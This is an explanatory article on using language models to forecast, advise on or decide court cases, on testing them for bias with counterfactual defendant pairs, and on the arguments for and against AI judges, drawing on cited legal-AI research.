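# Language models and legal decisions: whether courts should use them, and what testing them on verdicts shows about bias

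## Using a model in court and testing it on court decisions

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and so produces new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of a court's work consists of reading documents and writing them, and researchers have tried to predict court decisions since at least the 1960s, as Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, recount. Some governments have gone past prediction. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, describe a product from the company Equivant that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend, and that officials use in parole and detention decisions. (It weighs a list of factors and is not a language model, but it raises many of the same questions.)

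Many researchers in this field think that language models should not decide legal cases, yet some of them ask models to convict, acquit or sentence people. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) had models pass verdicts on invented defendants to look for prejudice against a dialect, while opposing the use of models for real verdicts. Whether such experiments contradict the researchers' objection depends on what happens when someone puts a case to a model and what that person does with the answer.

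### From a prompt to a verdict

Suppose a model's prompt is a short description of a trial that ends with the words "the defendant should be". The model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with a vocabulary of four words, in which scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The arithmetic is the same for a real vocabulary, which is far larger.

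The program writes an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running the model again. It can always pick the most likely token, but more often it draws one at random according to the probabilities. A word with a probability of 0.33 then comes up about a third of the time, and the same prompt can produce a conviction on one run and an acquittal on another. A setting called temperature controls how much the output varies. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature makes the top word more likely. In the textbook's example, the top word's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of zero the output should in theory never vary, but Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs on Trial* that in practice it still may.

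A researcher can read off a verdict without letting the model write anything. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify a sentence as positive or negative by checking which of those two words the model makes likelier as the next one, and the same trick works for "convicted" and "acquitted". If *a* is the score for "convicted" and *b* the score for "acquitted", and the researcher ignores every other word, then

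$$p(\text{convicted}) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}}$$

With *a* = 2.0 and *b* = 1.5, this comes to 0.62, and the researcher records a conviction. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that works for any list of options. It labels the options with letters, ends the prompt with an opening bracket so that a letter should come next, and compares only the scores for those letters.

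Comparing the two probabilities directly can mislead, because "convicted" may be the more common word after that kind of sentence, whatever the defendant said. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also measured both probabilities without the defendant's statement and corrected for them. Suppose the model gives "convicted" a probability of 0.06 and "acquitted" 0.03 without the statement, and 0.05 and 0.04 with it. "Convicted" is still more likely, but the statement has lowered its probability and raised that of "acquitted". Dividing each probability by its baseline gives 0.83 for "convicted" and 1.33 for "acquitted", so the corrected verdict is an acquittal.

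Researchers sometimes cannot get the token probabilities for a model's answer. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, that Gemini at that time gave none, and that the first token may belong to a preliminary remark instead of the answer. A researcher can then ask the same question many times and count the answers. The two methods should roughly agree, because token probabilities approximate how often the model would give each answer.

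That agreement holds only if the model answers straight away, and many current models write out a chain of reasoning first. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning changes a model's decisions considerably, and almost always for the better. On a set of arithmetic and probability problems, Qwen3.8-27B went from getting about half right to nearly all right when it reasoned first. Those problems had known answers and weren't trials, so the improvement doesn't show that reasoning leads to better verdicts. But it does mean that asking for a verdict immediately and asking for one after reasoning are different measurements, and a result from one may not hold for the other.

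The 0.62 is the model's probability that a particular word comes next, not the chance that the defendant did it. It may not even be a good guide to how strongly the evidence points one way. Duan and colleagues gave Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options, 100 puzzles in which they could calculate the true probability of each option and no clue favoured any option beyond its starting odds. Jev picked the most likely option every time, but it gave that option a probability of 89% on average, when the true figure was 36%.

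### Forecasting, advising, deciding and probing

Once there is an answer, people do quite different things with it:

1. Forecasting uses the model to estimate what a court will do.
2. Advising gives a judge something to take into account, such as a risk score, a recommendation or a draft.
3. Deciding makes the model's output the judgment.
4. Probing puts an invented or altered case to the model in order to learn about the model. No real case changes as a result.

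Forecasts, advice and decisions all count as deployment once someone uses them in a real case. A probe never does.

The same model and prompt could serve all of these purposes, which is probably why people confuse them, but they should be judged by different standards. A forecast is good if it matches what the court then does, even if the court gets the law wrong. If a court punishes one group more harshly than another for the same conduct, an accurate forecast has to include that harshness, but a decision that includes it is unjust. So a model could predict judges' decisions very well and be unfit to replace them because it reproduces their bias.

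Mahari, Ash and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Law and NLP* (natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text) that researchers blur this line. They say that predicting judgments might help people in a lawsuit anticipate a particular judge's quirks, or might reveal existing judicial bias, but that researchers typically present the task as modelling the "correct" application of law to facts.

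Much of the research called legal judgment prediction doesn't predict future decisions. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers and found only 12 that used data suited to doing so. Most of the others fed the system the "facts" section of a finished judgment. A judge writes that section knowing the outcome and selects the facts that matter to it. Medvedeva and McBride report an earlier experiment on the European Court of Human Rights that gives an idea of how much this helps. The best model scored 0.92 (on a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) with facts from final judgments, and 0.64 with facts the court had published before deciding.

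A lawyer who asks a model about a client's chances is both forecasting and deploying the model. The lawyer's main duty is to the client, so the lawyer wants the forecast to account for the judge's prejudices. It is also full deployment, because an error can harm a real person. Valvoda and colleagues note that most disputes settle before trial. A client who hears "30%" may settle or give up, so that no judge ever sees the case. The model still isn't judging, because the client can ignore the number and nobody has imposed anything on the other side. A careful lawyer would also qualify the number. Medvedeva and McBride observe that lawyers hedge their estimates because the client's account may not stand up or new issues may arise in court.

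When a judge asks a chatbot for a draft judgment, it is harder to say whether the model is advising or deciding, because the draft is formally advice but already contains an outcome. The judge makes the decision if they work through the record and would reject the draft if it were wrong, but the model makes it if they just skim the draft and sign. People tend to accept a machine's recommendations without enough checking (automation bias), so the second case is a real possibility, and inspecting the software won't reveal which one happened. Medvedeva and McBride think judges should not use prediction systems even to check whether a decision they propose to make agrees with the machine's.

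Valvoda and colleagues describe one proposal in which software replaces the judges of the lower courts and human judges hear the appeals. The software's decision would be final for everyone who doesn't appeal, though a supporter could still call this human oversight.

An auditor might run invented defendants through a tool that a court already uses. The tool is in deployment, but the audit is a probe. The auditor doesn't endorse the court's purchase by testing the tool, and someone who thinks the court should never have bought it has even more reason to want the audit. The auditor needs the same version of the tool, with the same prompt and settings, or the result will describe a different system. If the auditor gave the judge the tool's outputs on pending cases, the auditor would be advising the judge and no longer just testing the tool.

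When a researcher has a model sentence an invented defendant, nobody will carry out the sentence. We also can't infer what researchers think of AI judges from the fact that they ran such a probe. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal to find out whether a model could do a judge's job, and they began with some optimism that it might. Hofmann and colleagues also ran a probe, but not to answer that question.

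### Bias and inconsistency in an invented case

These researchers use small cases like the following. A defendant with one earlier conviction for theft took a $400 bicycle from outside a library and brought it back damaged a week later. The defendant is a man in version A and a woman in version B. The two versions are otherwise identical and form a counterfactual pair.

The defendant's sex is a legally irrelevant feature here, meaning a fact that should not affect the outcome under the law. The value of the bicycle and the earlier conviction are relevant, so if a researcher changed them and the sentence also changed, that would not indicate a problem.

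Suppose the model gives the man six months and the woman four. This difference alone doesn't show bias, because the model might have given the man six months and then four if the researcher had run version A twice. So the researcher first has to run each version repeatedly to measure how much the answer varies when the case stays the same.

If the gap remains after that check, the model is inconsistent on this case, because its decision changes when a legally irrelevant feature changes. But a single case can't show that the model is biased. Suppose the researcher writes 100 such pairs about different thefts, and the sentence differs within 30 of them. If the man gets the longer sentence in 15 of those pairs and the woman in the other 15, the model is inconsistent in 30% of cases but shows no bias between men and women. If the man gets the longer sentence in 28 of the 30, the model is biased,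 because the differences are systematically in one direction. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction. They still consider inconsistency a problem, since different sentences for similar offenders are unequal treatment even when no group is worse off overall.

Researchers can also miss a difference in how the model treats defendants if they count verdicts instead of comparing probabilities. Suppose the model is asked about guilt and gives "convicted" a probability of 0.70 for the man and 0.58 for the woman. Both are above one half, so a count of verdicts shows two convictions and no difference. In a case with weaker evidence, the same gap might put the man above one half and the woman below it, so that only the man is convicted.

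The attraction of a counterfactual pair is that nobody needs to know the right sentence. Four months may be correct, or six, or a fine. The researcher only needs to know that the two versions deserve the same treatment. (The price is that the pair can't reveal whether the model sentences well. A model that gave everyone forty years for the bicycle would pass.)

The researcher needs to identify correctly which features are irrelevant, and that varies with the offence. A defendant's job should make no difference in a bicycle theft case but may matter a great deal in a bribery case, because holding an official post can be part of what makes taking the money a crime. Hu and colleagues, who worked with Chinese criminal cases, give this example, and for certain features they excluded offences to which the feature might be legally relevant.

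### Whether to use a model, and what it does when asked

A researcher can condemn the use of a language model in court and still test it on court decisions without contradiction, because the two address different questions. Whether a court should use the model is a question of law, duty and who answers for a mistake. The test examines how the software behaves, such as what it does when the defendant is a woman instead of a man.

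Whether a model is biased and whether courts should use it are related questions, but answering one does not settle the other. Someone whose only objection to AI judges is that they are biased should reconsider if the bias goes away. But even if a model treated every counterfactual pair identically, Valvoda and colleagues would still object to making it a judge. They argue that automation could concentrate power and weaken the accountability of those who make the law, and that these risks would remain even if the models reached human ability. Conversely, a person could know that a model has a measurable bias and still favour using it, because the human judges in that court are more biased or because the alternative is no hearing at all. Mahari and colleagues, who are wary of automated judgments in general, allow that prediction may be useful in low-stakes disputes that might otherwise never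 reach court.

In the war-crimes experiment, Posner and Saran varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant to the appeal. GPT-4o disregarded this, but the American federal judges in the original version of the experiment had not. Posner and Saran don't conclude from this apparently favourable result that the model was the better judge. Law students had also disregarded sympathy, and few people would want students as judges. They write that whether the model judged better or worse than the judges may depend less on progress in AI than on "jurisprudential puzzles that have stumped scholars for centuries".

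## The case against letting language models decide legal cases

The argument that language models shouldn't decide legal cases usually rests on some mix of five claims:

1. Most of the reported success at predicting judgments isn't prediction.
2. A model trained on past judgments learns the injustice in them, and nobody has an independent list of right outcomes to correct it with.
3. Judges do more than work out what a judge would probably decide.
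4. Human supervision doesn't fix this, because people tend to accept what a machine recommends.
5. If every court uses the same model, every court makes the same mistakes.

Refuting one of these claims doesn't refute the rest. Someone could think that prediction now works very well and still object to a machine making law. Some of the claims can also become outdated, because they describe what models could do in a particular year, while others would apply even to a model as capable as the best human judge.

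### Whether the predictions are predictions

The high accuracy often reported in papers on legal judgment prediction is doubtful evidence that a model could do a court's job, mainly because few of the papers make real predictions. Medvedeva and McBride's review found them in only 12 of 171 papers. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) summarise the review in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* and attribute the problem to leakage, where information about the answer gets into the question. They compare it to teaching to the test and conclude that such studies give no real-world evidence that AI is useful for predicting judgments.

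In the crudest cases, the text the model reads contains the verdict. Researchers can remove it, but the judge's wording may still reveal the outcome. A judge who has decided against an employee may write that "the claimant failed to" do something, and a model can learn to associate that phrase with losing. Even if researchers remove such phrases, the judge's findings of fact remain, and these can be enough to determine the outcome.

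*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese landlord who sued a restaurant for unpaid rent. The restaurant produced a closure notice and chat messages as evidence that it had left on 31 May 2023, while the landlord said it was still there in July. The judge found that the restaurant hadn't left before 7 July and so owed the rent for June. A model that is given this finding doesn't have to resolve the conflicting evidence, which was the hard part.

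Liu and colleagues used 657 civil cases to test how much the judge's findings help a model predict rulings. The court could grant each claim in full, grant it in part or reject it. GPT-4o predicted 56% of these rulings correctly when given the facts as the judge found them, and 51% when given the parties' evidence instead. The real gap may be wider, because the researchers had to extract the lists of evidence, like the facts, from finished judgments.

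In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied phrases that give away a case's outcome. They took 33,158 claims from judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal, and trained a simple program to predict the result of each claim from three-word phrases in its summary. The program used 5,000 phrases, and the researchers flagged 200 of them as likely to give away the outcome. The full program scored 62 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. A version that saw only the 200 flagged phrases scored 56, which was still higher than the score of about 51 for legal experts who read the same summaries.

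But when Watson and colleagues deleted those 200 phrases and retrained the program, it still scored nearly 62. They conclude that finished judgments contain a usable signal and that researchers should clean them instead of throwing them away.

That's a reasonable answer to the claim that giveaway phrases explain everything, but the experiment is less precise than its numbers make it look. A language model picked the 200 phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with it only 53% of the time. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages, which the employee could have written on the form before any judge saw the case. So some of the "giveaways" may be legitimate information. Deleting phrases also removes too little, because the remaining text still contains the judge's selection of facts.

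A newer model doesn't obviously help if the input stays the same. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts sections of 22 recent free-speech judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. It agreed with the court in 77% or 82% of cases, depending on the prompt. Answering "violation" every time would also have scored 77%, and 82% is only one more case. These results don't show that the model can predict this court's decisions, though 22 cases are too few to rule it out.

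The right fix is to use only documents that existed before the decision. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) did this for 102,721 American civil cases in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*. They made a new forecast each time a document entered the record, using nothing filed later. A language model extracted information from each document. A forecasting model then combined that information with the results of similar earlier cases and the track records of the judge and the law firms to estimate the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The researchers tested the forecasting model on cases that began later than the ones it had learned from.

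It was right 61% of the time, whereas always predicting that the plaintiff would lose would have been right 44% of the time. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95–97% of the time. So it is possible to forecast real cases, some of them very accurately.

More information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved the forecasts for predictable cases but did little for unpredictable ones. Once Lera and colleagues accounted for the length of a case, forecasts didn't become more certain as the file grew. The missing information may never have been in the file, or the law may have left the outcome open. Either way, a model that had to decide the unpredictable cases, and couldn't answer "too close to call", would have very little to base its decisions on.

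### No answer key

Even if researchers removed all the leakage and a model matched the courts every time, it would match their mistakes too. Mahari and colleagues point out that the usual method treats past judgments as the ground truth, although they are decisions made by particular people. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on Chinese cases, more accurate predictions went with more bias, which suggests that this is a practical worry.

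Comparing language models with risk scores shows how unusual the problem is. COMPAS, Equivant's tool for predicting reoffending, produces predictions that can later be checked against what happened. The news organisation ProPublica checked them in 2016. Kapoor and colleagues report that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and that its false alarms were twice as common for Black defendants as for white ones. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* recounts Equivant's reply that the scores were well calibrated across groups, meaning that the same score went with the same rate of re-arrest, whatever the defendant's race.

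Both sides could be right. Take these invented figures for 100 defendants in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50, of whom police re-arrest 30 | 20, of whom police re-arrest 12 |
| Rated low risk | 50, of whom police re-arrest 10 | 80, of whom police re-arrest 16 |
| Not re-arrested | 60 | 72 |
| Not re-arrested but rated high risk | 20 (33% of the 60) | 8 (11% of the 72) |

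In both groups, a high rating means a 60% chance of re-arrest and a low rating means a 20% chance, so the tool is calibrated. Yet among people who were not re-arrested, those in group A were three times as likely to have received a high rating as those in the other group. Nobody can determine from the data which kind of fairness matters more.

The two sides could at least argue about re-arrests, although these are an imperfect record of crime because they depend on whom the police choose to arrest. But no later event shows that a sentence should have been four months instead of six. A successful appeal shows that a higher court disagreed, but only for people who appealed, and the higher court is also made up of human judges. A developer who wants to know whether a model sentences correctly can therefore do little except compare its sentences with those that judges gave.

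The record can be unjust even if no judge was prejudiced. Lera and colleagues note that American state courts deal largely with small, routine claims, often brought by companies against people who have no lawyer. A model trained on these cases will learn that such defendants usually lose. Some of them owed the money and others may have had a good defence that nobody made for them, but the two groups can look the same in the court's records.

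*Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* describes other ways the data can mislead. Clerks who anonymise judgments may remove a fact that explains the result but leave in a postcode or an employer, from which a model can infer a person's background. And if judges publish text that a model drafted, developers may train later models on it, and those models would then learn the same skew from more cases.

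A defender of AI judges can answer some of these objections well. Human judges also learn from past cases, and a developer can test a model for bias and retrain it far more easily than anyone can retrain a judge. Current models also learn from much more than judgments, and they needn't copy what courts do. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o disregarded the defendant's likeability, although the human judges had taken it into account.

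This works for differences between defendants, which counterfactual pairs can reveal. But if courts have been sentencing everyone too harshly for some offence, the model can treat every pair of defendants identically and still be too harsh on all of them. To correct that, somebody has to decide what sentence the offence deserves, and if the developer decides, the developer is setting sentencing policy.

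### Making law and answering for it

Valvoda and colleagues object to AI judges mainly because judges in common-law countries, such as England, India and the United States, make law as well as apply it. Courts there must decide new cases in the same way as earlier ones with similar facts, so a decision in a case unlike any before it becomes a rule for other people. Their example is *Roe v. Wade*, in which the US Supreme Court had to consider the morality of abortion, the division of power between the states and the federal government, and how to interpret a constitution as society changes. A model can learn from older cases what judges used to think, but the Court had to decide whether the law should change.

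An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel, 2022), warns against thinking of a breach of law as if it were a tumour. A tumour is there or it isn't, whatever the doctor says, so a program can in principle compete with the doctor at finding it. In law, the paper argues, the judge's decision can change what the truth is, so there is no independent fact for a better program to detect.

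The contrast is overstated for much of what courts do. Whether a man took a bicycle from outside a library is a question of fact, like whether a patient has a tumour, and a court that convicts the wrong man has made an error. The contrast fits better when a court must decide whether someone behaved reasonably or how many months a theft deserves. The argument about making law is also weaker in countries such as France and Germany, where earlier decisions carry weight but don't bind later courts.

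Even in common-law countries, most cases may make no new law. Lera and colleagues cite research in which judges said only a small minority of their cases were hard. This is an argument for letting a model decide the easy cases and pass the rest to a judge.

It is hard to know which cases are easy. Among 10,000 cases in which Lera and colleagues' system predicted a win or a loss with more than 90% confidence, between 300 and 500 would end differently. Many of those would be ordinary surprises, but in some the judge may have noticed that the usual rule didn't fit. If the model had decided the cases, all 10,000 would have ended as it predicted. Nobody would have seen the exceptions, and the law would have had fewer chances to develop.

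Lawyers use the term "distinguishing" for noticing that a rule doesn't fit and explaining why an earlier case that looks similar shouldn't control the current one. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel suspect that models did so badly at predicting failed claims because the task requires this skill. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the standard kind of model scored 75 out of 100 at predicting which claims would succeed but 10 at predicting which would fail, where random guessing scored 11.

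In one of their cases, *Wetjen and Others v. Germany*, religious parents had caned their children, and the state placed the children in foster care. The parents complained that this interfered with their family life, and they lost. An earlier complaint had succeeded in a case that also involved religion, alleged violence at home and state intervention. The researchers say a human lawyer could tell the two cases apart fairly easily, but the best standard model got *Wetjen* wrong. A model the researchers designed to learn about claims as well as outcomes got it right and raised the overall score on failed claims to 24. These were small models of a kind that chatbots have long since overtaken, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model can do.

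More recent systems can apply a rule. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o one of two real precedents that pointed to opposite results, and it applied the precedent correctly, whereas the federal judges in the original experiment tended to discount it. A court with a large backlog might want a system that follows precedent this way. But the experiment didn't require the model to judge whether the precedent was a good one, which is the part of deciding cases that worries Valvoda and colleagues.

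Judges also owe people reasons. The losing side needs to know why it lost in order to appeal, and the public needs to know the rule in order to follow it or campaign against it. Valvoda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that legal models struggled to explain their decisions. That has since changed, and Posner and Saran think any lawyer would find GPT-4o's short opinions coherent and familiar.

In Raina and colleagues' free-speech cases, GPT-5.4 nearly always went through the court's four steps, asking whether the state had restricted someone's speech, whether the law allowed the restriction, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was proportionate. Law students who compared the model's analysis with the court's scored the steps at about 4 out of 5 for thoroughness. Raina and colleagues, however, call the analysis structurally complete but shallow.

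They also found that a prompt written by a legal expert produced the most thorough reasoning but didn't make the predictions more accurate. The sample is again small, but the result suggests that a well-written opinion isn't proof of a sound decision. Before writing its analysis, the model also produced between about 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of internal reasoning on average. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to users, so a losing party could examine the opinion but not how the model reached it.

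Nobody can directly observe how a judge reaches a decision either. The complaint about leakage was that judges select the facts to suit a decision they have already made, which would make their opinions an unreliable record of how they reached it. If reasons matter because they reveal what caused the decision, human judges may not do much better than a model.

The stronger reply is about responsibility. A human judge signs the opinion, which other judges can criticise and a higher court can overturn. The judge also has to live under the same law as everyone else. Valvoda and colleagues think this matters a great deal, because lawmakers who feel the effects of a bad rule have a reason to fix it. With a machine judge, they say, it isn't clear whether to blame the researchers who designed it, the engineers who built it or the company that provides it, and choosing among them is a political decision.

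A legislature could make that decision and hold the company or the court liable for errors. An injured person would then get compensation, but the model still wouldn't live under the rules it applies. Juries are a harder objection to answer. They usually give no reasons and nobody punishes them for a bad verdict, yet common-law countries trust them with serious crimes. The defence of juries has to be that jurors are members of the public who are subject to the law they apply. Someone who accepts that defence can consistently reject an AI judge, but their objection then rests on the model not being subject to the law rather than on the quality of its explanations.

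For this reason, Valvoda and colleagues separate technical problems from risks that they expect to outlast any technical advance. They expect better models to reduce all the technical problems they list, which are judging a witness's honesty or intentions, making moral decisions and giving reasons. The lasting risks include concentrated power, lost accountability and the fragility of a system that depends on software.

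These critics are much less worried about automating lawyers. A lawyer's argument succeeds if it persuades a judge, which can be measured. Clients can also sue a bad law firm or switch to another, whereas litigants can't move their case to a different court because they dislike the judge's software.

### Whether a human judge can keep the model in check

The usual compromise is to let the model advise and the judge decide. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin man objected that the court had sentenced him using a COMPAS score whose scientific validity he couldn't challenge, because the company kept the method secret. The state's supreme court allowed such scores under conditions listed in *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*. The score can't determine the sentence, the judge must give independent reasons, and the report containing the score must include a warning about the score's limits.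 Valvoda and colleagues observe that courts have been relaxed about secret software in cases like this because an identifiable judge remains responsible.

The main question is then whether the judge really decides. Valvoda and colleagues fear that judges will overestimate the software and defer to it. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* attributes such deference to time pressure and to interfaces that let users accept a suggestion with one click. Its argument is based on how people work with software, not on an experiment with judges.

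It also reports two incidents that are closer to direct evidence. In New Jersey, a federal judge's intern used ChatGPT for research, and the judge issued an order containing invented quotations from cases. In Mississippi, a federal judge's clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft an order, and the order referred to parties and allegations that had nothing to do with the dispute. Both judges had to withdraw and rewrite their rulings after lawyers noticed the mistakes.

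These incidents show that a judge's signature doesn't guarantee that anybody checked the text. They don't clearly show judges deferring to AI, because the intern and the clerk trusted it and the judges may simply have trusted their staff. These errors were also the easiest kind to find, since a lawyer can look up a quotation and discover that it doesn't exist. There is no similar way to check whether a draft gives too little weight to a witness.

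Two incidents can't show how often this happens. Researchers could measure it by giving judges the same case files with no recommendation, a sound one or a deliberately bad one, and counting how many judges the bad one swayed. They would also need to look for the opposite failure, in which judges follow the model only when it agrees with their prejudices. Such judges don't have automation bias, but they aren't correcting the model either.

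People who favour supervision can say that these problems depend on how the software is designed. Some trials of the software in Singapore withhold its suggestion until the user has made an outline, and require users to complete a checklist or give reasons before accepting a draft. It seems plausible that this helps, because someone who has already formed a view can compare the suggestion with it. Valvoda and colleagues mention another possibility, that an expert could review every automated decision if reviewing is quicker than deciding.

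Reviewing a model's draft judgment is quick mainly because the reviewer skips work that a judge deciding the case would have done. Suppose that one in 50 of a model's drafts is wrong and a judge reviews ten a day. The judge will see one bad draft a week, and to find it must read all 50 case files as carefully as if each draft contained a mistake. The court then saves little more than the time it takes to type the judgments.

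Secrecy makes the check harder still, because a judge can't easily tell that a score is wrong without knowing how the company calculated it. Kapoor and colleagues add that vendors sell predictive tools on the promise of full automation and then, when the tools perform badly, point to a disclaimer in the small print that nobody should rely on them alone. The company can then blame the judge for trusting the tool, and the judge can reply that the court bought it for that purpose.

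### The same error in every court

If 100 courts face the same new legal question and each judge independently has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, ten courts will be wrong on average. If all the courts instead use one model that has a 10% chance of getting the question wrong, the average is still ten, but there is a 90% chance that no court is wrong and a 10% chance that all 100 are.

The average does not show how often courts would disagree. The independent judges would all reach the same answer only about three times in 100,000, so their decisions would almost always conflict. A losing party could point to the conflict on appeal, and a higher court could settle it. If the one model is wrong, every court gives the same wrong answer, and their agreement makes it look right.

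Real judges aren't fully independent of one another, since they go to similar law schools and read the same precedents. But they vary more than a single program does, and Valvoda and colleagues think the legal system relies on that variation. Other judges can act as a check on a biased or incompetent one, and automation removes some of those judges. It also speeds up the creation of precedents, so a bad rule can spread before anyone has time to challenge it. Valvoda and colleagues recommend that courts keep a diversity of adjudicators, whether human or machine.

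A widely used tool can repeat one error in many courts, and something like this has already happened with simpler software. Kapoor and colleagues describe the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that courts in more than half of American states use and that can lead them to refuse bail. Its developers trained it on 1.5 million cases from across the country. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was ten times lower than in those data, so the national patterns didn't hold there and the tool's standard for judging a defendant dangerous was badly wrong.

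Canada had a similar problem when its prison service made decisions about Indigenous prisoners using risk tools that had been developed and tested mainly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the country's supreme court held that the service had broken its duty to keep accurate information, because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

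If courts shared a language model, lawyers with access to it could also rehearse their arguments on it, which they can't do with a human judge. Kapoor and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt can change a model's output significantly. A law firm could try hundreds of versions of its argument and file the one that worked best, and any trick it found would work in every other court that used the model.

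One argument for using the same model in every court is consistency. The law is supposed to treat like cases alike, and a person's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. A single update can also correct a shared error in every court at once, while 100 judges have to learn separately. This is an advantage if somebody notices the error and the people it has already harmed can reopen their cases. But whoever controls the update can also change the outcome of cases across the country overnight, which is the concentration of power that worries Valvoda and colleagues.

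Buying models from several companies might not restore much variety. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked various models to vote as Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases and found that the models' positions were closer together than the justices' were. Models that agree about politics may still make different mistakes, and the justices are unusually divided on contested cases. Still, a court that uses models from three companies to get independent opinions ought to check that the opinions are independent.

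### What better models would change

Better models could forecast decisions more accurately, but they won't fix the problem with the old evidence about prediction. Fixing it requires documents written before the decision. Progress also makes the evidence harder to trust in one respect, because a model trained on more of the internet is more likely to have the judgment in its training data. Raina and colleagues used only recent cases because they found in early experiments that models had memorised well-known ones.

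Bias between similar defendants should be easier to reduce, since developers can measure it. Legal decisions will still have no answer key to check them against, however good the models get. Models' explanations have already improved much, and models that can watch and listen to a witness may get better at judging honesty. Even with these improvements, a machine would lack the authority to make law, and the question of who is responsible for its decisions would remain open.

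Supervision could get harder as models improve. If a model goes from one error in 50 drafts to one in 500, a judge who reviews ten drafts a day will go about ten weeks between errors, and few people would still be reading closely by then. The model would make far fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them would probably get through. Every court would also have a reason to choose the same better model, so shared errors could become rarer but affect more courts.

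Someone who objects to AI judges because of power and accountability has to accept that courts might one day reject a system that makes fewer errors than human judges. Valvoda and colleagues take this problem seriously, and write that refusing to use language technology in law at all could be a moral failure comparable to denying patients a new treatment.

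## The case for using them, and how they compare with human judges

Refusing to let models decide cases also harms people, mostly those who never get a hearing. Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's $1,000 deposit and a lawyer would charge $1,500 to get it back. The tenant will probably give up, however good the claim is. Valvoda and colleagues, who oppose automating judges, accept that software could make legal help faster, cheaper and more predictable in price, and bring it to people who live far from any provider.

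Suppose 80 tenants can't afford to sue their landlords, and 56 of them are in the right. Without a hearing, all 56 lose money they are owed. A model that decided all 80 cases and got 15% wrong would make 12 mistakes. These numbers are invented, but a model would have to be very inaccurate to do more harm here than no hearing at all.

The comparison leaves out other remedies, such as hiring more judges or simplifying the procedure for small claims. Landlords would also get free hearings, and the companies that already bring so many small claims would presumably bring more if suing cost nothing.

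People who do get a hearing may get a rushed one. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, used to review complaints that lower-court judges had failed to consider key evidence or to rule on part of a case. She now works on an AI decision-maker. According to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, it would make mistakes but would always have enough time for its cases.

Private arbitration may be the easiest place to start. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture that Eric Posner gave in April 2026, describes AI arbitration platforms that promise much cheaper and faster decisions, including one from the American Arbitration Association. An arbitrator makes no law for anyone else, and both sides have agreed to the process, so the objections about lawmaking and accountability are weaker there. (They don't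 vanish, because a customer who clicked "I agree" may not have noticed the arbitration clause.)

Courts could also give a model only part of a judge's work. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf* (2026) introduces a paper that tries to identify the steps in deciding a case where courts could use a high-performing model without violating due process, the right to a fair procedure.

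### How much human judges differ

Judges differ, and the tenant would get whichever one was available, so it isn't fair to compare a model with an ideal judge.

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. He trained several models, each on one judge's past rulings, and a general model on rulings by many judges. If judges were interchangeable, the general model should have been more accurate, because it had 20 to 100 times as much data. It scored 83 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, while the best single-judge model scored 93. The single-judge models also didn't predict other judges' rulings well.

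Zambrano chose custody because French law lists factors for the judge to consider but doesn't give them weights, so rulings in other areas of law may vary less. Judges in Pau ordered shared custody in 20% of rulings and judges in Montpellier in 5%, but some of that difference may be because parents in the two cities asked for different things.

Random assignment removes most of that doubt. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) used 112,312 civil cases from American federal trial courts and confirmed that the courts assign cases to judges at random. Over many cases, judges in the same court should therefore get a similar mix, so a lasting difference in their results must come from the judges.

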